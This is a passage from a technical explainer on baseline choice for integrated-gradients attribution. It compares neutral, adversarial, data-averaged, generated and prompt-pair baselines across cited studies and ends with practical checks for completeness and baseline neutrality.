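$$x' = \arg\min_{x_0} \lVert x_0 - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_0) = f_0$$

Here f₀ is the neutral prediction. In his example (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, the average input is (0, 0) and the neutral output is 2. The average input has an output of 1, so it isn't neutral. The nearest neutral input is about (−0.37, 0.13). For the input (3, 0), this baseline gives attributions of about 2.13 and −0.13, which fall between those from the two neutral baselines tried earlier.

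The rule normally yields a single baseline, but that baseline depends on how one measures distance. Suppose x₂ is a length in millimetres, and we convert it to centimetres and adjust the model so that its predictions stay the same. Differences in x₂ now contribute less to the distance, so the nearest neutral input moves to about (−0.02, 0.96) in the original units, and the attributions become 2.96 and −0.96. For images, one must similarly decide whether a small change to every pixel is a greater distance than a large change to a few.

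Hentschel reserves this baseline for cases where a single baseline input must be shown, such as an audit. The nearest neutral input may lie in a gap between real observations, and the line from it to the input being explained may pass through other unrealistic inputs. Lerma and Lucas's adjusted black image follows a looser version of the same rule. It uses black instead of the average, and λ controls how far the output can be from neutral.

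### Moving the prediction towards neutrality

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, specify the baseline as a prediction instead of an image. Their method starts at the image being explained and changes it until its prediction is as close to neutral as it can get:

1. Choose the neutral prediction q, which here means equal probabilities for all classes.
2. Find the shortest path from the model's prediction p for the image to q.
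3. Mark waypoints at equal distances along this path.
4. Change the image so that its prediction approaches the first waypoint, then continue from the changed image to the next, and so on.
5. Integrate the gradient of the target logit along the images visited, and reverse the sign so that the attributions describe the way back to the original image.

The shortest path in step 2 uses the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Because probabilities add up to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. If θ is the angle between the points for p and q, the shortest path along the sphere is

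$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q}$$

and squaring each coordinate turns the points back into probabilities. With two classes, the halfway point between a probability of 0.99 and one of 0.5 is 0.82, while the ordinary average is 0.745. The distance from 0.99 to 0.90 is more than twice the distance from 0.60 to 0.51. Equal spacing therefore places more waypoints where the model is nearly certain, which is where equal steps in pixel values can miss sudden changes. With the settings for ResNet-18, a completely confident prediction needs about 125 waypoints.

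Step 4 uses the gradient to determine how to change the pixels, but corrects its direction for how strongly each change affects the whole prediction. It also favours smooth changes, in which neighbouring pixels change together, and limits how much the prediction and the pixels can each change in one step.

By completeness, the attributions approximately add up to the logit at the input minus the logit at the image the method actually reaches, which may not be neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek measured the shortfall from neutrality as log C minus the entropy of the final prediction, where C is the number of classes. Without the limit on pixel changes, the shortfall averaged 0.15 on ResNet-18 and 2.4 on ResNet-50, equivalent to predictions spread evenly over about 860 and about 90 of the 1,000 classes. The limit tends to increase the shortfall, but it makes the integration more accurate. Even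 with the limit, the attributions on ResNet-50 missed the actual difference in logits by 42 per cent on average, compared with 1 per cent on ResNet-18.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared their method with ten others on 1,001 ImageNet photographs. The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability recovers as pixels are restored to a blurred copy, starting with the top-ranked ones. The aligned insertion score also deducts points if the share of attribution restored differs from the share of probability recovered. Higher is better for both. In the table, FR stands for FRInGe, IG for ordinary integrated gradients and Blur for a variant that starts from a strongly blurred copy and gradually removes the blur.

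| Network | Aligned: FR | Aligned: IG | Aligned: Blur | Insertion: FR | Insertion: IG | Insertion: Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.597 | 0.443 | 0.577 | 0.492 | 0.415 | 0.563 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.619 | 0.581 | 0.481 | 0.621 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.662 | 0.641 | 0.570 | 0.694 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.691 | 0.588 | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.761 | 0.673 | 0.735 | 0.709 | 0.647 | 0.758 |
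| VGG-19 | 0.588 | 0.479 | 0.596 | 0.503 | 0.450 | 0.567 |

FRInGe beat ordinary integrated gradients on every network and had the best aligned score of all the methods on five of the six. The blur method had the best insertion score on every network, possibly because the test also uses blurring. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe on some of the same photographs, so its scores may be somewhat optimistic. FRInGe is also slow. On ResNet-18 it took 55 seconds per image, compared with 2.9 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 steps, and on ResNet-152 it took 319 seconds, compared with 15.

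A faster version, FRInGe-B, combines all classes other than the explained one and targets a probability of 1/C for the explained class. In a test on 64 images, it took 0.6 seconds per image, compared with 6.5 for the full version. But the remaining probability can all belong to one other class, so the endpoint may be an image that the model confidently classifies as something else, which the absence-of-signal condition was meant to prevent.

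### Other starting points determined by the model

Adversarial gradient integration, introduced in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021), is designed to avoid the need to choose a reference input. It follows the steepest path from the image to an adversarial example that the model assigns to another class, and accumulates gradients along the way. Because there can be very many other classes, the method averages the result over several random ones (reviewed in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024).

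*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) argues that adversarial baselines remove the ambiguity of choosing a baseline, because the model defines them. They remove the choice between black and grey, but the attribution still depends on which classes one samples and how one searches for the adversarial example. The attribution also explains why the model chose one class over the sampled ones, rather than why its prediction differs from a neutral one.

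Local path integration uses real images that the model treats similarly to the input as baselines. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) ran each model on its training images and grouped the images by their logits, forming nine groups for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. They divided each group further and selected the image closest to the centre of each part. To explain a new image, the method finds its group and draws 20 baselines from that group's selected images, drawing more often from larger parts.

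Yang and colleagues justify this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 2.5 and 3.5 at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). They consider this misleading, because x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at both inputs. A baseline close to the input, and equally far from it in both features, gives the ratio 3 to 1. However, the attributions from (0, 0) correctly explain the change in output from that baseline. The output at (1.5, 1.5) is 6, and the function has already reached 4 by (1, 1), where the formula x₁ + 3x₂ still applies. A nearby baseline leaves that part of the output unexplained.

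The baselines are therefore derived from the model's outputs, but they are not neutral. If a baseline has almost the same target output as the input, there is little difference to attribute. But with 1,000 classes and only nine groups, most baselines probably show a different class from the input.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On VGG-16, the insertion scores were 0.487 for local path integration, 0.484 for adversarial gradient integration and 0.425 for ordinary integrated gradients. On ResNet-34, they were 0.547, 0.531 and 0.489. The researchers report that local path integration consistently did best, but on ResNet-34 its deletion score was 0.257, worse than the plain gradient's 0.175 at the input (lower is better for deletion).

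Yang and colleagues' results for adversarial gradient integration contradict those of Martino and Tschiatschek, who found it worse than ordinary integrated gradients on all six networks they tested. On ResNet-50, for example, its insertion score was 0.423, against 0.481 for integrated gradients. The two studies used different networks and settings. Yang and colleagues replaced missing pixels with average values, while Martino and Tschiatschek used a blurred copy of the image.

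### Invisible changes

Any search that uses gradients can make the output neutral through changes that nobody can see. A linear model shows how this happens. Suppose a logit is the sum of w_i x_i over the 150,528 values of a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Lowering every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and raising every value with a negative weight by 0.01 reduces the logit by about 15. The photograph looks the same as before. If the altered copy is the baseline, each attribution is

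$$w_i(x_i - x'_i) = 0.01\,|w_i|$$

The formula no longer contains the pixel's value, so images of a cat and a car get the same heatmap. In a real network, the heatmaps would differ because the gradients depend on the image, but they would still measure how sensitive the network is to faint noise, not how much the visible content contributed.

Martino and Tschiatschek also tested their method without smoothing, following the gradient directly. In their ResNet-18 example, the entropy rose substantially while the images stayed visually close to the original, and the heatmap was speckled. Correcting the direction for its effect on the whole prediction made the entropy rise more evenly, but the heatmap was still speckled.

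Most of FRInGe's advantage depends on smoothing, which makes it harder to reach neutrality through fine noise. Without smoothing, its aligned score on ResNet-18 was 0.399, below the 0.443 of ordinary integrated gradients, and it was also worse on four of the other five networks. A neutral target and a shortest path were therefore not enough to improve the explanations. How much smoothing helps is uncertain, because a test that starts from a blurred image may give smooth heatmaps higher scores.

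Smoothing alone does not produce neutrality. When Martino and Tschiatschek penalised roughness in the image but not in the individual changes, the entropy in their example rose by only about 1 per cent of its maximum. The user must also choose the strength of each penalty. Martino and Tschiatschek chose the strengths separately for each network, largely by insertion and deletion scores, so the endpoint depends partly on how those tests represent missing pixels.

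Keeping the baseline close to a chosen image reduces the number of possible baselines, but the smallest change that makes the output neutral is often too faint to see, as in the adjusted black image. This matters less when the search starts from black than when it starts from the photograph, because with a black start the difference between input and baseline still contains the whole photograph. The choice of black is still arbitrary, and so is the measure of distance.

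A baseline restricted to a single colour cannot contain a hidden pattern. However, it has only three numbers to adjust, one per colour channel, so the result is usually just the colour that gives the most neutral output, and objects of that colour get no attribution. In Tan's comparison, which used a single value for all pixels, this restriction raised the score on the convolutional network but lowered it on ResNet18.

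None of these image restrictions carries over directly to text. Embedding components have no neighbours as pixels do, so smoothing across them has no clear meaning. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that a version for language models would need its own restriction and separate testing. An all-zero input already gives a neutral output for Llama-3.2 but does not make a good baseline, so finding a neutral output is not the difficulty for language models.

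## Using real or realistic inputs as baselines

Real inputs can also serve as baselines. An image classifier has learned to process photographs, so its output for a photograph is more reliable than its output for noise or solid black. But a photograph has content of its own, such as a dog or a boat, which can affect the explanation. Averaging the attributions over many baseline photographs reduces the effect of any single one. Alternatively, one can choose a baseline for its content, to explain why the model gave one output rather than another.

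### Expected gradients

Expected gradients draws baselines at random from the data, computes integrated gradients for each and averages the results. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced the method partly because a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution. The attribution of feature i is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big]$$

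where D is the reference distribution, usually the training data with equal weights, and 𝔼 is the average over baselines x' drawn from it. A black pixel still gets nothing from baselines that are black in the same place, but it can get an attribution from all the others.

For each baseline, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x'). Averaging both sides gives the form of completeness that Lundstrom and colleagues state for distributions of baselines:

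$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[F(x')\big]$$

The average output over the data is often close to neutral without any search. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes are equally common and VGG19 predicts each class as often as it occurs, the average probability of "matchstick" is about 0.001, the neutral value that the black image did not produce.

The individual baselines still carry signals, and averaging only removes what varies from one photograph to the next. If every photograph in a collection of boats has water along the bottom, the water in a new photograph differs little from the baselines, so it gets little attribution even if the network uses water to recognise boats. The same water could get a large attribution if the baselines came from a more varied collection.

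Using many baselines also takes more computation. With 200 baselines and 50 steps for each, one explanation needs 10,000 gradients instead of 50. Erion and colleagues reduce this by drawing a new baseline and a new point on the line each time:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

U(0,1) means that every α between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Two hundred draws need only 200 gradients, but the result is a random estimate, so completeness holds only approximately. Halving the typical error takes four times as many draws.

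Erion and colleagues needed a fast method because they used attributions during training, for example to penalise an image classifier if neighbouring pixels had very different attributions. A single draw per training example was enough for this, since the errors average out over many training steps. That averaging doesn't happen when explaining a single photograph, and they used 100 draws for their heatmaps.

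They also compared attribution methods on 18 benchmark scores, using artificial data with correlated features. Expected gradients beat ordinary integrated gradients on 17 of them, but often only slightly, for instance by 3.731 to 3.667 on one score and 0.906 to 0.905 on another. They report a p-value of 0.00007, which overstates the strength of the evidence because it is calculated as if the 18 scores were independent, when many of them are variations on the same test.

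Using a real image as the baseline doesn't make the images along the path realistic. The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a boat is a faint cat overlaid on a faint boat. Most networks were never trained to classify such images, but integrated gradients gives the gradients there the same weight as those near either photograph.

### Averaging the inputs or the attributions

An alternative that requires less computation is to average the data and use the result as a single baseline. In a linear model, this gives the same attributions as expected gradients. A feature with weight w and value v gets an attribution of w(v − v') from a baseline value v', and averaging this over the baselines gives w times the difference between v and the average baseline value.

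In a nonlinear model, even the total attributions can differ. For example, suppose f(x) = x², the data points are −1 and 1, and the input to explain is 2. With the average data point, 0, as the baseline, the attribution of x is 4 − 0 = 4. Expected gradients instead averages the attributions for the baselines −1 and 1, which are both 4 − 1 = 3, so its result is 3.

The two answers come from different comparisons. The average output in the data is 1, and the output for the input being explained exceeds it by 3. The average input lies between the two data points, where the function is lower than at either of them. For any function that curves upwards like this one, the output at the average input can't exceed the average output (Jensen's inequality).

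The average of many photographs is a greyish blur that resembles none of them, and a network's output for the blur can be far from its average output for the photographs. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, doubt that averaging over a training set solves the baseline problem, because objects appear in different places and the average image often resembles a uniform colour. This objection is correct for a linear model. In a deep network, expected gradients still gives different results from a uniform baseline, because the network processes blends of the input with real photographs rather than with the blur.

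### Weighting real inputs by how neutral they are

The average output over the data can be neutral even if hardly any individual baseline is. Hentschel, who wants explanations to start from a neutral prediction, therefore gives more weight to real inputs whose own predictions are close to neutral. He calls the method canonical integrated gradients. For a model that predicts a single quantity, it works as follows:

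1. Run the model on every training input and calculate how far each output is from the neutral prediction f₀. This gap is r_i = f(x_i) − f₀.
2. Give each input a preliminary weight q_i that shrinks as the gap grows.
3. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average output is exactly f₀.
4. Compute integrated gradients from each training input and average the attributions with these weights.

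The preliminary weights follow a bell curve:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-\frac{1}{2}(r_i/\tau)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\frac{1}{2}(r_j/\tau)^2}}$$

The bandwidth τ determines how quickly the weights fall. Hentschel suggests a value such that only about 5 per cent of the training inputs have a smaller gap. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the gaps under the preliminary weights, the adjusted weights are

$$w_i = q_i\left(1 - \frac{\mu\,(r_i - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

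If this formula makes a weight negative, one has to solve the adjustment again under the condition that no weight falls below zero.

For example, suppose the neutral prediction is 2, the bandwidth is 0.5, and three training inputs have outputs of 1.5, 2.1 and 4. The preliminary weights are 38.2, 61.8 and 0.02 per cent, which give an average output of 1.87. The adjustment changes the weights to about 17.0, 83.0 and 0.1 per cent, which raises the average to 2. The input with an output of 4 contributes almost nothing, whereas in expected gradients it would have a weight of one third.

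The adjustment is possible only if the neutral prediction lies between the lowest and highest outputs in the data. If it doesn't, Hentschel advises treating this as a sign that the model is badly calibrated or that the data have changed, rather than forcing a baseline.

#### A regression with a known answer

Hentschel's function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ allows an exact comparison because each feature's attribution depends only on how that feature's term changes. The neutral output is 2. The table gives the attributions for the input (3, 0), calculated from his formulas and average results.

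| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input, (0, 0) | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| Expected gradients | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Canonical integrated gradients | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

The average input gives the wrong total for this question, because its output is 1 rather than 2. Expected gradients and the canonical method agree on the total but divide it differently. Expected gradients gives x₂ = 0 no attribution, because x₂ averages 0 in the whole population. The canonical method gives it a negative attribution, because x₂ averages 0.44 among inputs with a neutral output. That average is above 0 because an input with x₁ near 0 must have x₂ near 1 to reach an output of 2.

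Concentrating the baselines on neutral inputs also makes the average attribution more precise. The attributions have a variance of 1.83 across baselines, compared with 7 for expected gradients, so expected gradients needs nearly four times as many baselines for the same precision.

#### Digits and house prices

In the second experiment, a small network classified 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits with 98.1 per cent accuracy. Hentschel compared four baselines on 540 test images and measured each pixel's importance by its average absolute attribution. The correlation with the canonical method was 0.989 for expected gradients and 0.990 for the average image, but 0.754 for a black image.

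This agreement holds for averages over all 540 images. For individual images, expected gradients gave the same most important pixel as the canonical method only 55 per cent of the time, and the average image did so 59 per cent. Expected gradients and the average image each typically shared about four of the five most important pixels with the canonical method, while the black image shared two or three. Users can therefore choose fairly freely among these realistic baselines to find which pixels a model relies on in general, but not to explain a single decision.

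The digit experiment also suggests that real inputs neutral on all of a classifier's outputs are hard to find. The canonical weights were spread over the equivalent of about 341 of the 1,257 training images. A network this accurate is rarely undecided between all ten digits, so many of these baselines are probably clear digits whose logits balance only on average. The reference distribution is then neutral as a whole, much as in expected gradients, even though many of its images are not. The gain in precision was correspondingly small, since expected gradients needed only about 8 per cent more baselines for the typical image. Real inputs close to neutral on every output would be even rarer with 1,000 classes or a language model's whole vocabulary.

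For the Ames house prices, the model's output for a house with average features corresponded to about $155,000, and the average baseline output of expected gradients to about $163,000. The canonical method matched the neutral value of $165,000 exactly. The methods again gave almost the same feature importance over all houses, with correlations of at least 0.995, but the most important feature differed in 17 to 20 per cent of individual houses.

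Explaining 1,000 houses took 18.7 seconds with expected gradients and 1.5 seconds with the canonical method. Most of this difference comes from the number of baselines, since expected gradients used 1,000 and the canonical method used a little over 120. With all 1,465 training houses as baselines, the canonical method took 17.6 seconds. Dropping most of these baselines hardly changed the results, and even with 36 the correlation with the full version was 0.997.

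These experiments show how much the methods agree and how precise they are, but they don't test which explanation is more accurate. Hentschel measures the error of expected gradients as its distance from the canonical attributions, which assumes that the canonical question is the right one. In a companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), he again argues that the reference population should depend on the question, this time for Shapley values, another way of dividing an output among features.

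### Baselines made from parts of the input

Shapley values also inspired baselines that keep part of the input and remove the rest. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. The number of feature combinations doubles with each additional feature, so an exact calculation is impractical for an image. *Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces an approximation called Shapley integrated gradients. The method divides an image into patches and creates baselines by keeping random selections of patches and filling the rest with a default value such as zero. It then averages the attributions over these baselines.

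A patch that a baseline keeps gets no attribution from that baseline, because it matches the input. The missing patches share the change in output from restoring them. The method therefore measures a patch's contribution both when few other patches are present and when most are. It still needs a default value for the missing patches, and an image with some patches blacked out is hardly more realistic than an all-black one.

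The published algorithm also differs from its supporting proof, which requires every number of kept patches to be equally likely. The algorithm strongly favours the lowest and highest numbers. With 100 patches, about half of the baselines would keep no patches, making them identical to the default image, and nearly all the others would keep 99.

In a small simulated maze where the exact Shapley values are known, the method ranked contributions more accurately than zero, average or random baselines did. Liu, Chen and their colleagues also removed the top-ranked pixels from 500 ImageNet photographs and recorded how often the network still predicted the same class. The results were similar to those for zero and average baselines and show no clear improvement, although the heatmap in their example of a bird follows the outline more closely.

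### Letting the input determine the weights

Weighted integrated gradients gives more weight to baselines that appear to produce better explanations of a given image. For each baseline, *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* ranks the pixels by attribution and counts how many of the top-ranked ones it has to mask to halve the target output. The baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count, so two baselines that require masking 1,000 and 4,000 pixels get weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

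The study used six baselines, none of them a real photograph: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two images of random noise. In the study, "expected gradients" means the equally weighted average over these six. The table gives averages over seven image classifiers. The overlap score measures how much of the highest-ranked area lies within hand-drawn outlines of the object.

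| Weights | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0575 | 0.4071 | 0.60 |
| By masking score | 0.0428 | 0.4554 | 3.45 |

The deletion score improved partly because the weights themselves come from a masking test. The overlap score is more independent of that test, and it also rose on all seven classifiers. But the masking test needs a value for the masked pixels, so the method still requires choosing how to represent missing content.

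Weights that depend on the input also change what each image is compared with. The attributions add up to F(x) minus the weighted average output of the baselines. If black gets the most weight for one photograph and noise for another, the two explanations have different starting points, so their totals aren't comparable. Expected gradients and Hentschel's method avoid this by using the same reference distribution for every input.

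### Choosing a comparison on purpose

For some tasks, a particular group of real inputs is the obvious reference distribution. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish simulated particle collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from background events, which are collisions that known physics explains. Physicists want to know how the heavy-quark collisions differ from the background, so background events are a natural baseline.

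The usual baseline of all zeros makes little sense here. Some measurements can't be zero, and an angle of zero is a specific direction rather than a missing one. Bardhan and colleagues took about 20 events from each of ten background processes, computed integrated gradients using each of the 200 events as a baseline, and averaged the results. They weighted the processes equally in one version and by how often each occurs in another. They then averaged the attributions over 5,000 events with the new quark.

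All three baselines ranked the total momentum at right angles to the beam first, which is plausible because the heavy quarks release more energy than the background processes. Two other features should matter for the same reason, but they were missing from the zero baseline's top five. The zero baseline and the equally weighted background gave high ranks to the masses of certain particle jets, even though these masses barely differ between the two kinds of event. The background weighted by frequency ranked them much lower.

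To test the rankings, Bardhan and colleagues retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. With up to about 15 features, the networks that used the background rankings were more accurate than those that used the zero ranking. This result supports using the background baseline to select features, but it is weaker evidence about the original network, because a feature can be useful to a new network even if the original one didn't use it. When they removed features from the input instead, they found no clear pattern, probably because many features overlap.

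### Generated images of another class

With more than two classes, the comparison has to specify the alternative class. Shih and colleagues give the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. A round shape helps explain why it classifies a picture as an apple, but not why it chooses apple over orange, since both are round. The explanation for that choice should include colour.

Explaining the difference between the two class scores isn't always enough to show why a picture is classified as an apple rather than an orange. With a black baseline, the probability of "orange" may stay near zero all the way from the baseline to the picture of an apple. Subtracting it then changes almost nothing, and the explanation is still about why the picture is classified as an apple at all. Using a picture of an orange as the baseline solves this. If the orange has the same shape, size and position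 as the apple, only the colour differs, so only the colour can get an attribution. Pixels that match the baseline get no attribution, which is a flaw when the baseline is black but here removes what the two fruits have in common.

Shih and colleagues want a baseline that the classifier assigns to the other class, that looks realistic and that stays close to the input. Each requirement excludes a different kind of bad baseline. Without realism, the nearest "orange" could be the apple with an invisible pattern of noise. Without closeness, it could be a training photograph of an orange on a different table, and the table would then appear in the explanation. They combine the requirements as

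$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \Big(\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x})\Big)$$

where R is the probability that the image is realistic and S_t is the classifier's probability for the other class.

They produce such images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They modify an existing version that converts images from one class to another, replacing its usual component for recognising classes with the classifier they want to explain. Randomising the classifier's weights should change any heatmap that reflects what the classifier learned, but they found that the heatmaps didn't respond properly to this test without the replacement.

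The explanation also depends on the generator. If most oranges in its training data lie on wooden tables, the generator might turn the table brown as well as changing the fruit. The explanation would then include the classifier's response to the table, even though it was meant to cover only the fruit.

#### Replacing the straight line

Even when the baseline is realistic, the straight line between it and the input passes through unrealistic images that look like double exposures. Latent integrated gradients addresses this by interpolating inside a generator, a model that turns a short vector of numbers, the latent code, into an image. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) describes the original version, which comes from a method called MedXGAN. It finds the latent codes for the input and for a realistic baseline with a classifier output of about zero, then moves gradually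 from one code to the other and generates an image at each step. The intermediate images should show one plausible picture changing into another.

The formula they give multiplies each pixel's total change by its average gradient over the m images $x^k$:

$$\mathrm{LIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x^k_i}$$

Multiplying each pixel's average gradient by its total change preserves completeness on a straight line, but not necessarily on a curved path, where pixels change at different speeds. For the function x₁x₂, consider a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) on which x₁ grows steadily and x₂ always equals x₁². The average gradients are 1/3 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, and each input changes by 1, so the attributions add up to 5/6, although the output rises by 1. Multiplying the gradient by the change at each step and adding up the results gives 1/3 and 2/3,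 which add up to 1.

Sobieski and Biecek find a baseline using only the classifier's outputs, whereas MedXGAN needs access to the classifier's internals. They generate many slight variations of one image, record the classifier's score for each and train a small network to predict the score from the latent code. The gradient of this network gives the direction in which to change the code. In their experiments, a direction found from a single image could change the classifier's decision for a whole dataset, for example from young to old in photographs of faces.

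Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, do without a generator. They select a real image from another class as a reference, but don't use it as the baseline. Instead, they change the input step by step until the network represents it in nearly the same way as the reference:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \tilde f(x+\delta) - \tilde f(x^r) \rVert^2$$

Here x^r is the reference image, δ is the change to the input, and f̃ is the vector of activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The changed image is the baseline, and the intermediate images form the path. For example, to explain why a network recognises a handwritten 5 rather than a 6, one would change the 5 until the network represents it like a 6.

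The baseline stays close to the input, so differences in background and position between the two images matter less. In Zhuo and Ge's example of a Doberman, a black baseline assigns attribution to the white background and none to the dog's dark fur, while the changes found by their method are concentrated on the dog's body. But the formula doesn't require the resulting baseline to look like a member of the other class. As in other gradient-based searches, the change can be mostly faint noise. The baseline also depends on the choice of reference image.

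### Pairs of prompts

Random real baselines are less suitable for text. Two unrelated sentences usually differ in length and in the role of the word at each position, so a blend of them has no clear meaning. A pair of prompts that differ in a single fact avoids both problems. Take these two, with the second as the baseline:

- The capital of France is
- The capital of Italy is

A suitable target output is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If this difference is 6 for the first prompt and −5 for the second, the attributions add up to 11 when the second is the baseline. Neither prompt has to be neutral, because the comparison is between two definite answers. Swapping the prompts only flips the sign of every attribution, because both directions use the same straight line.

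At the level of words, the result is trivial. Only "France" differs from the baseline, so it gets the whole 11 and every other word gets 0. The pair becomes useful when one applies integrated gradients to the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, an online post, describes this version, in which the straight line runs from a baseline activation to the actual one. With a pair of prompts, the baseline activation is the one that the second prompt produces. If h and h' are a layer's activations for the two prompts, activation j gets

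$$A_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha$$

where F now stands for the target output as the rest of the network calculates it from that layer.

In a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, the activations for "The", "capital" and "of" are the same in both prompts, because the country comes later. Only the positions of "France" and "is" can get an attribution. If a layer's activations contain everything that the rest of the network uses, their attributions add up to 11 again. The results might look like this:

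| Activations | At "France" | At "is" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| After an early layer | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| After a middle layer | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| After the last layer | 0 | 11 | 11 |

In these invented numbers, 6 of the 11 points move from "France" to "is" between the early and the middle layer. This shift would show where the model transfers the information about the country to the last word, from which it predicts the next token.

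One can then apply the method to the individual components of those layers, such as the attention heads, which move information between tokens. If a few heads get nearly all the attribution, they are candidates for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. To check this, one runs the first prompt but gives all the other components the activations they had on the second prompt. If the logit difference stays near 6, the selected components are enough to distinguish the two countries. Attributions from different layers should not be added, because an early head can act through a later one and the sum would count the same effect twice.

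Both ends of the line are now activations that the model produces for real text. The embeddings don't shrink towards zero along the line, which avoids the distortion that normalisation causes with a baseline of zeros. If the embeddings of "France" and "Italy" are equally long and at right angles, the vector halfway between them still has 71 per cent of their length. However, this halfway vector doesn't correspond to any country, and the model could respond to it differently than to either word.

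The two prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens, so that each position has a counterpart. "France" and "Italy" are single tokens in many vocabularies, but "Liechtenstein" usually isn't. The prompts should also differ only in the fact of interest. If "Italy" were written in capital letters but "France" were not, some of the attribution would go to components that respond to capital letters.

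A circuit found in this way explains only the difference between the two prompts. Both ask for a capital, so a head that recognises this request has the same activation in each. It therefore gets an attribution of 0, even though the model could not answer correctly without it. To find that head, we would compare "The capital of France is" with "The currency of France is" and explain the logit of "Paris" minus that of "euro". The heads that identify the country might then get attributions of 0.

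## Checking a baseline before relying on the explanation

Four checks can expose an unsuitable baseline or a faulty calculation. In order of increasing effort, they are running the baseline through the model, comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output, repeating the explanation with other baselines, and deleting the features the explanation ranks highest. No check can prove that a baseline is right, because that depends on the question being asked.

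### The whole output at the baseline

Checking the baseline takes one forward pass through the model. The whole output is worth recording, because with 1,000 classes, a near-zero probability for the target class is weak evidence that the baseline is neutral. Entropy gives a quick summary. If a classifier gives the baseline 0.95 for "matchstick" and splits the rest equally among the other 999 classes, the entropy is 0.54 nats, compared with 6.91 for a neutral prediction.

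*Back to the Baseline* reports the top five classes that a ResNet50 network predicted for eight images often used to represent missing content. The network confidently predicted a class for most of them.

For a model that predicts a quantity, one can record its output on the baseline alongside the average outcome, and for a language model, the most probable next tokens given the baseline. A random baseline needs several runs, since one noise image may be neutral and another may not be. For a reference distribution, one can record the average output and how much the outputs vary.

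A baseline with a neutral output may still contain conflicting evidence that cancels out, and its output doesn't show how the model behaves along the rest of the line to the input. Recording the target output at ten or twenty points along that line takes little extra computation. If nearly all the change happens close to the baseline, as can happen with zero embeddings in Llama, the attributions mostly describe how the model responds to inputs that barely differ from the baseline.

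### The sum of the attributions

The next check is to add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x'). If g(α) is again the target output at the point α of the line, the attributions calculated with m steps add up to

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)$$

which approximates the integral of g', the exact change in output. If g is smooth, the error is roughly

$$\frac{g'(1) - g'(0)}{2m}$$

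so doubling the number of steps halves it. For the function x² with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, ten steps give 1.10 and a hundred steps give 1.01, while the correct total is 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 steps for an error within 5 per cent, which can serve as a starting point. If the error doesn't shrink as the number of steps grows, the cause may be a mistake in the code. The program might, for example, compute attributions for a logit but compare their sum with a probability, or preprocess the baseline differently in two places.

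The completeness check tests only the numerical integration. Completeness holds for every baseline, so a black image, a noise image and an unrelated photograph all pass with enough steps. The input also passes as its own baseline, because the attributions and the change in output are then all zero. A baseline close to the input tends to need fewer steps, since the model behaves almost linearly over a short distance. Choosing the baseline with the smallest error would therefore favour baselines so close to the input that there is almost no change in output to explain.

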